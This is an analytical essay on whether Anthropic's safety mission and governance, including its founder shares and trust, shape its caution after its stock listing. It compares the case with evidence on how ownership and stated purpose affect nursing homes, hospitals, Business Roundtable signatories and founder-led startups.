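Powerful founders control all four companies below OpenAI in the table, and the companies' scores range from 2.01 to 0.47, so founder control isn't enough for good safety practice. It also can't explain Anthropic's first place, because the panel graded the company before its founders had their special share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra voting power.

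The founders' share is weak evidence of a safety mission, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is better evidence, because founders who only wanted to keep power would not have needed to let someone else choose four of the seven directors.

Freedom from outside investors doesn't guarantee caution, and neither does founder control. DeepSeek was funded by its parent hedge fund and had no public shareholders, yet it got an F. Google DeepMind has had a rich parent company since 2014, so it doesn't have to raise money for each new model, but it competes for resources inside a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google DeepMind's score could reflect Alphabet's wealth, its founders' early concern about AI, or both.

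### Customers who pay for reliability

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, including banks, insurers and drugmakers. A bank that uses Claude to handle customers' accounts wants a model that follows instructions, keeps data private and says nothing embarrassing. Gadinis contrasts this with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising in its chatbot. Advertising earns the most when users keep talking, and users find a less restrained chatbot more engaging. SpaceX's prospectus described Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility and control.

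Commercial interest can therefore explain a good deal of Anthropic's caution, including its work on reliability, its pledge to keep advertising out of Claude, and much of its documentation. But having business customers isn't enough to make a developer careful about everything. Mistral also sells mainly to businesses, and it came last in the index.

Anthropic's customers, like its investors, may be partly a result of its mission. Founders who wanted a careful company had a reason to choose buyers who reward care, and Gadinis writes that Anthropic chose to avoid the pressure of advertising. Anthropic may also have turned to businesses because ChatGPT already had most of the consumer market. Under the first explanation, customers are one way the mission makes Anthropic cautious, while under the second they are a separate cause of its caution.

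Commercial incentives are the weakest explanation for precautions against very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion a year. A company worth $1.5 trillion, about the valuation KSL reported before the listing, can expect to lose at most $150 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would spend up to that much on prevention, even if the world would benefit from 30 times as much. The probability and the disaster's cost are invented, but there would be a gap for any disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

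Anthropic's strict biology filters are a good example. Amodei says Anthropic adopted them after tests of whether its models could help people with biology gave worrying results, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use Claude for biological weapons. The filters presumably annoy the drugmakers among its customers, who have legitimate questions about dangerous biology, and a company selling only reliability would have tried harder to avoid annoying them.

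The motives for other costly choices are less clear. The founders wrote to investors that delaying the general release of Mythos meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But Anthropic gave selected organizations early access so they could secure their software, which is also a service to large customers. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. However, rules may cost a company less if it already follows them. Anthropic lost customers by refusing to sell to companies based in China and by turning down the Pentagon's terms, although a reputation for principle may have won it others.

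Thompson, a technology analyst, argues that Anthropic's sincere belief in its commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. If the people in charge are sure that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, they can regard almost any sale as good for the mission. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because sincere and cynical founders would make many of the same commercial decisions.

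### What would count as evidence after the listing

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. This is also a fair test of the mission, because it requires caution when caution is most expensive. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, announced 11 days after the listing, doesn't meet this condition because the company had just raised more money than any other in a public offering. Still, the delay is mildly encouraging, since Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

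Anthropic may not miss a target for some time. If it has a one in four chance of disappointing investors each quarter, which is a guess, the chance of at least one disappointment is 68 percent in a year and 90 percent in two (1 − 0.75⁸). Two years, until late 2028, therefore seems a reasonable period to wait for one.

During that time, these events would count in favor of the mission:

- After a bad quarter, Anthropic holds back a profitable model because of a danger that customers wouldn't notice.
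- It keeps its biology filters even if rivals drop theirs and win customers by doing so.
- The trust removes a director for being too willing to accept a risk.

Evidence against it would include Anthropic loosening its filters or release rules soon after disappointing results, with no new evidence that the danger had fallen. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar possibility with ABC News, asking whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as they compete with open Chinese models that will answer almost anything.

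The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of Anthropic before and after its listing, with the July 2026 edition as the "before" score. Google DeepMind and OpenAI can serve as the comparison group, because Google DeepMind's parent has been public for years and Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its own listing. If Anthropic's score fell by 0.3 points or more relative to both, one expert's change of mind could not explain the drop. It would suggest that the listing had weakened Anthropic's safety practice, unless something else had happened to Anthropic alone.

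A steady score would be harder to interpret, because customers who pay for reliability could keep it steady even if the mission had no effect. If the founders and employees voted to dissolve the trust during a dispute over a dangerous model, that would be stronger evidence against the mission's influence than any change in the index.

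## Hospitals, nursing homes and benefit corporations: mission and conduct outside AI

Anthropic's stock market listing is a single event, and its effect on the company's caution may take years to appear. In health care, thousands of organizations do the same work under different kinds of owner. Charities run some nursing homes and investors run others, and many homes have changed owners without moving. Studies of these organizations have far larger samples than a study of nine AI developers could.

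### Why a nonprofit might be more careful

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist largely because some customers can't check the quality of what they pay for. A daughter who pays for her mother's nursing home, for example, can't see whether anyone turns her mother in bed at night, so an investor who owns the home could employ fewer night nurses and keep the savings. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to the people who control it, so they gain less by cutting care. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call this theory, known as contract failure, the leading economic explanation of why nonprofit businesses exist.

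Suppose that cutting quality saves an amount c, of which the person in charge can enjoy a share s. With probability p someone finds out, and the person in charge loses L. Cutting quality then pays if

s × c > p × L

Suppose cutting nurses would save $1 million but carry a 10 percent chance of discovery, which would lead to a $5 million loss. An owner who keeps all the savings would gain $1 million against an expected loss of $500,000, so the cut is profitable. A nonprofit manager might enjoy only a fifth of the savings, perhaps as a higher salary. That manager would keep the nurses, because the $200,000 gain is smaller than the same expected loss.

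*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) objects that comparing what the two managers would gain from cheating is a mistake, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Under the formula, one reason to be wary of that comparison is that the nonprofit manager may also have less to lose. If that manager owns no stake in the home and would lose only $1 million if caught, the expected loss is $100,000, and cheating pays again.

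Hwang and Lund also see limits to the theory of contract failure. One of their nonprofit examples is AAA, the American federation of motor clubs, which has more than 59 million members. The theory doesn't explain AAA very well, because a stranded driver can easily tell whether the tow truck came.

Hansmann's argument depends on the ban on paying out profits, so it would hold even for a nonprofit with no stated purpose. People who care about patients may also prefer to work for nonprofits, and this effect would be closer to that of a mission. A simple comparison of nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes measures both effects together.

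### Nursing homes by type of owner

In 2009, Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. A later article, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, gives their combined results for four measures of quality.

| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
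| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07–1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 0.91 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78–1.04 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82–1.05 |

Nonprofit homes did about 11 percent better on staffing than for-profit homes and had about 9 percent fewer pressure ulcers. They also looked better on the other two measures, but those differences could be due to chance. The reviewers estimated that if nonprofits ran every home, there would be 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers in the United States and 600 fewer in Canada.

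Every statistically significant result favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the 82 studies and for-profit homes in only three. If each of those 43 studies had been equally likely to favor either type, the chance of a split at least this favorable to nonprofits would be about 1.5 in a billion. That calculation treats the studies as independent, but some of them probably counted the same homes. Even so, chance is not a serious explanation for this split, whereas it still is for the results from nine AI developers.

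Differences other than ownership could explain why for-profit nursing homes score worse on quality. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, used quality audits of all 10,168 German homes, 41 percent of them for-profit. The for-profit homes did worse in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10 percent less, so lower prices may explain some of the difference in quality.

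In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Most privately run Swedish homes are in buildings that the public sector still owns. A local authority that hires an operator can inspect the home and replace the operator more easily than a family can, which might make it harder for an operator to cut care unnoticed. That would fit Hansmann's theory, though the study wasn't designed to test it.

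### Smaller differences among hospitals

Ownership seems to matter less in hospitals. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera et al., 2014) summarized earlier reviews, including one that combined 14 American studies of hospital deaths. Patients in for-profit hospitals had a 2 percent higher risk of dying than those in nonprofit ones (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.8 percent). The difference was 9 percent in dialysis centers, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. For-profit hospitals were also paid 19 percent more for care, although the results on payments varied widely between studies.

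If 10 percent of patients die in nonprofit hospitals and 10.2 percent die in for-profit ones, a relative difference of 2 percent, a study needs roughly 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.002² = 360,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An effect of that size among AI developers would be undetectable.

Small effects are also sensitive to the choice of studies. In 2008, Karen Eggleston and colleagues reviewed 31 observational studies of hospital ownership and quality and found that whether for-profit hospitals looked worse depended on the data source, the period and the region. According to *Comparing public and private providers*, a review of European hospital services, the overview by Herrera and colleagues found no clear difference between public providers and private ones, whether for-profit or nonprofit.

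In two studies from 2026, for-profit hospitals did worse on some measures and better on another. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 percent of nurses in for-profit American hospitals said that staffing was not safe, compared with 54 percent in nonprofit ones. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that a slightly smaller share of heart attack patients died during their stay in for-profit hospitals, 6.26 percent against 6.53 percent, but that patients there were more likely to have another unplanned admission within 30 days.

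Ownership is more clearly connected with what hospitals choose to do. Jill Horwitz, a law professor, compared the services that American hospitals offered between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, such as open-heart surgery. Government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, such as psychiatric emergency care, and nonprofits were in between. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to an unprofitable service may be testing for dangers that customers don't notice. A mission could affect whether a developer runs such tests, even if it has little effect on how reliably its products work.

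### When the owner changes

For-profit hospitals are less likely than nonprofit ones to be rural or to be major teaching hospitals, so comparing the two groups partly compares different places and patients. A hospital that converts from nonprofit to for-profit status stays in the same town, so researchers can use difference-in-differences, as in the comparison of OpenAI with its rivals.

In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the controls. Changes in death rates and quality of care were similar in both groups, and the converting hospitals did not shift away from treating poor patients. This suggests that part of the gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals comes from where they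 are and whom they treat. The converting hospitals may also have already been behaving like businesses, so the change in legal status altered little.

Conversions don't happen at random either. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, a 2026 German study, matched hospitals on many characteristics but couldn't observe why each one was sold. The reasons might include staff shortages, management mistakes or changes in the region's other hospitals. A hospital that is sold after an unusually bad year may well do better the next year under any owner, but in a before-and-after comparison the improvement would look like the buyer's doing. A hospital already in long-term decline would make the buyer look worse than it was.

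A sale can also affect nearby hospitals used as controls, just as OpenAI's rivals may have reacted to its restructuring. The German researchers therefore repeated their analysis without competitors within 15 kilometers. AI developers all compete in the same market, so no rival can be assumed to be an unaffected control.

Research on American home care agencies gives reason for caution about using quality ratings to judge a change of owner. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 agencies that changed hands between 2016 and 2019, of which 60 went from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit. Three years later, their official quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. The improvement was in measures that the agencies reported themselves, such as whether patients had become better at bathing. Their patients went to the hospital and the emergency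 room just as often as before. The new owners may have improved care in ways that don't prevent hospital visits, or they may have become better at filling in the forms.

### What private equity did to nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, their share of American nursing facilities rose from less than 1 percent in 2005 to 9 percent in 2015. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership raised patients' death rate by 11 percent, so a group of patients that would otherwise have had 100 deaths would have 111.

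One of the two kinds of selection the study had to deal with was that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the researchers compared each home before and after its purchase. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, used the same method and gave a first estimate of 10 percent, with a total of 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

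The second problem was that homes took in patients with lower health risks after a purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made the new owners look better than they were. To correct for this, the researchers used distance as an instrument, which is a statistical term for something that influenced which home a patient entered without influencing how sick the patient was. Distance influenced the choice because people tend to choose a home nearby.

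Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of patients who live close to a private equity home go there, compared with 10 percent of those who live farther away. If 15.4 percent of the first group die and 15.0 percent of the second, living nearby adds 0.4 percentage points to the death rate. Living nearby led an extra 20 percent of patients to enter the home, so entering it raised their death rate by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 percentage points. The method fails if people who live near these homes are already sicker. It also measures the effect only on patients who would choose a home for its location.

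Staffing, patients' well-being and compliance with care standards all declined after the purchases, which helps explain the extra deaths. These results are more convincing than a difference in death rates alone, because they show how an owner's decisions could have affected patients.

Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) adds that the data included enough ordinary for-profit homes to compare with those owned by private equity. The effect is therefore separate from that of being a for-profit home or belonging to a chain. How strongly owners push for profit can evidently matter even among for-profit businesses. For AI developers, then, who the investors are and how soon they want their money back matter at least as much as whether the company is formally a business.

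### Promises by 181 chief executives

Health care studies mostly measure the effect of ownership. The best-known case of a stated purpose on its own comes from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. From 1997, the association said that companies exist principally to serve shareholders. In August 2019, 181 of the chief executives signed a statement that committed their companies to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Signing it did not change any company's owners or legal duties.

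*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other public companies. It gave the most weight to companies that resembled the signatories in size, profitability, debt and foreign sales. Its data on federal violations came from a database that covers penalties above $5,000.

Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than other companies to have a violation in a given year. In the weighted sample, 54.3 percent of companies had a violation each year, which implies rates of roughly 65 percent for signatories and 44 percent for the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories did not improve relative to the other companies after signing. The data covered only one or two years after signing, and the pandemic disrupted both, so slower improvement remains possible.

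In *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same signatories. Their study used ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In both 2019 and 2021, the signatories scored higher than other companies on employees, communities, human rights and emissions. Signing also predicted further gains in how companies treated communities and employees, though the result for employees was fragile. It predicted no further gains on the environment.

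The disagreement between the two studies is mostly about what to measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores, but they cite research showing that such scores depend on how much a company discloses rather than how well it complies with the law. Dammann and Lawrence reply that the scores they used rely on relatively objective measures, and that a signature is useful to investors if it predicts scores investors care about. That is a reasonable defense of the signature as information for investors, but violations are better evidence of whether a company's workers are safe.

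The AI Safety Index could mislead in the same way, because it also rewards publishing. Its "current harms" domain is less prone to this problem, but AI has no equivalent of a public database of penalties.

Dammann and Lawrence also looked at whether companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, an action that is harder to fake. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave than other companies. The comparison adjusts for size, debt and industry but not for whether a company had any Russian business to leave, which weakens the evidence.

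### Why the signatures may mean something anyway

Dammann and Lawrence theorize that breaking a public promise damages a chief executive's reputation. A signer who never meant to keep the promise is more likely to break it, so that person can expect more reputational damage on average. Sincere executives should therefore be more willing to sign. If so, a signature is evidence of what an executive already believes, and it can predict conduct without changing it.

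The scores fit this account. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Business Judgment and ESG* (2024) reports that signatories scored above average both before and after signing, which suggests that signing and scoring well both reflect a fairly stable trait of the company. The same could be true of an AI developer's safety mission.

Critics doubt even this. According to Fortune (2021), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (the law professor who also doubts Anthropic's trust) searched the governance documents of 136 signatories for signs of a new purpose and concluded that the Business Roundtable's statement was largely for show. Nearly all the executives they studied had signed without asking their boards for approval. The Business Roundtable rejected the paper and its method. Three years after the statement, Pope found in *Does the Business Roundtable Really Open the Door to CSR?* that the association and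 its members were making more public commitments but had not improved their actual practices much.

An AI developer's founding mission is a stronger commitment than these signatures in at least one way, because founders who state a purpose at the start can choose staff and investors to suit it. The executives who signed ran companies that were often decades old, with staff, customers and habits already in place, and one person could sign in an afternoon. The Roundtable's record is therefore a good reason to distrust a mission adopted late, but a weaker reason to distrust a founding mission.

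### Benefit corporations and B Corps

Unlike the Roundtable's statement, a benefit corporation's purpose has some legal force, but Dammann and Lawrence note that relatively few public companies have chosen this form. Researchers therefore have far fewer public benefit corporations than hospitals to compare, and private companies publish much less about their conduct.

A certified B Corp, by contrast, gets its label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses a company's social and environmental conduct before certifying it. Certified companies should therefore look better than others even if certification doesn't change how they behave. A fair test would follow companies from before they applied and compare those that were certified with those that narrowly failed.

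The same caution applies to benefit corporations, since founders who choose that legal form probably already cared about the public benefit. To measure the effect of the charter itself, a researcher could look for companies that had to adopt one for an unrelated reason, or for disputes in which directors used the legal freedom it gives them to turn down a profitable option.

### How long founders' choices last

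A founding mission can affect a company years later only if some part of it survives. The sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan studied whether founders' ideas survive in the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology companies in Silicon Valley from 1994. Interviewers asked each founder what organizational model they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive what model they had in mind now (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001, *Labor Pains*).

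The researchers sorted the answers by how each company meant to choose its staff, keep them and control their work, and found five common models. Founders with a "commitment" model, for example, wanted employees to feel like a family and hired people who fit the culture. Those with a "star" model hired highly talented people and gave them little supervision.

| Founder's model | Companies | Chief executive has the same model |
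|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 21 | 71% |
| Bureaucracy | 9 | 67% |
| Star | 15 | 53% |
| Engineering | 50 | 52% |
| Autocracy | 10 | 40% |
| None of these | 48 | 54% |

Of the 153 companies, 85 (56 percent) stayed in the same category. If founders' and chief executives' models had been unrelated, about 22 percent would have matched. Founders' choices therefore lasted in many companies, but the typical company was only about six years old, and 44 percent had already changed.

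Among the companies with usable data on staff turnover, 57 percent of those still led by a founder had kept the original model in every respect, compared with 23 percent of those with an outside or later chief executive. A new leader may have changed the model, or the company may have hired a new leader because it already wanted to change.

The founders described the past from memory and could have adjusted their accounts to fit what happened later. But a founder's original model predicted how many managers and administrators the company had years later, while the current chief executive's model didn't. If the founders had adjusted their accounts, the chief executive's model should have been the better predictor.

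Companies that changed their model also had higher staff turnover. The researchers analyzed the square root of each company's yearly turnover. Their simplest equation predicts 2.594² = 6.7 percent turnover in a company that kept its model and (2.594 + 3 × 0.660)² = 20.9 percent in one that changed all three parts of it. (The paper gives a difference of only 3.9 points because it squares 3 × 0.660 by itself.) Longer-serving employees accounted for most of the departures, and higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth. But the researchers couldn't date the changes exactly, so in some companies the departures may have come before the change.

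*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a later study of young companies in the region, argues that changing the founders' model destabilizes a company more than replacing the founder does. The departure of OpenAI's safety researchers for Anthropic resembles this, since they had joined one kind of company and found themselves in another.

These models describe how a company treats its employees, not what it promises the public. A company might keep its founders' hiring habits long after it drops their ideals. Burton and O'Reilly, who studied companies from the same project, separated the values leaders expressed from how the companies managed their staff. Researchers studying AI developers would likewise need to record what founders said about safety and check separately whether their companies still fund it.

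### How much of this applies to AI developers

The evidence for an effect of ownership is strongest where customers can't judge quality and owners can keep what they save, as in nursing homes. It is weaker for hospitals, where the study of conversions found no effect on deaths. A declared purpose without a change in ownership can help identify companies with better ratings, but the Roundtable's signatories had more violations.

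Like nursing homes, AI developers have customers who can't easily judge quality, including whether a developer tested for rare dangers. But the results for nonprofits don't apply to Anthropic, a for-profit company that is free to pay its investors. They apply more directly to OpenAI, whose 2025 restructuring removed a limit on investors' profits and left a nonprofit in control. OpenAI is only one case, though, so its outcome can't show what conversions usually do.

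The victims may also be different. Poor care in a nursing home hurts its residents, but if someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of those who die will never have been the developer's customers. A nonprofit that serves its customers faithfully could still endanger everyone else, so Hansmann's theory supports a safety mission only if the mission also covers people who aren't customers.

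Finally, nursing homes don't race to be first with a new kind of care, and a cautious home rarely has to fear that a careless rival will make its caution pointless. Hospitals offer some evidence about competition, though. In a 2009 study, Horwitz and Austin Nichols found that nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services, and less likely to offer unprofitable ones, where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market. If AI developers respond the same way, a safety-minded company surrounded by commercial rivals will come to resemble them, and a comparison made today may find that its mission has less effect than it did at the founding.
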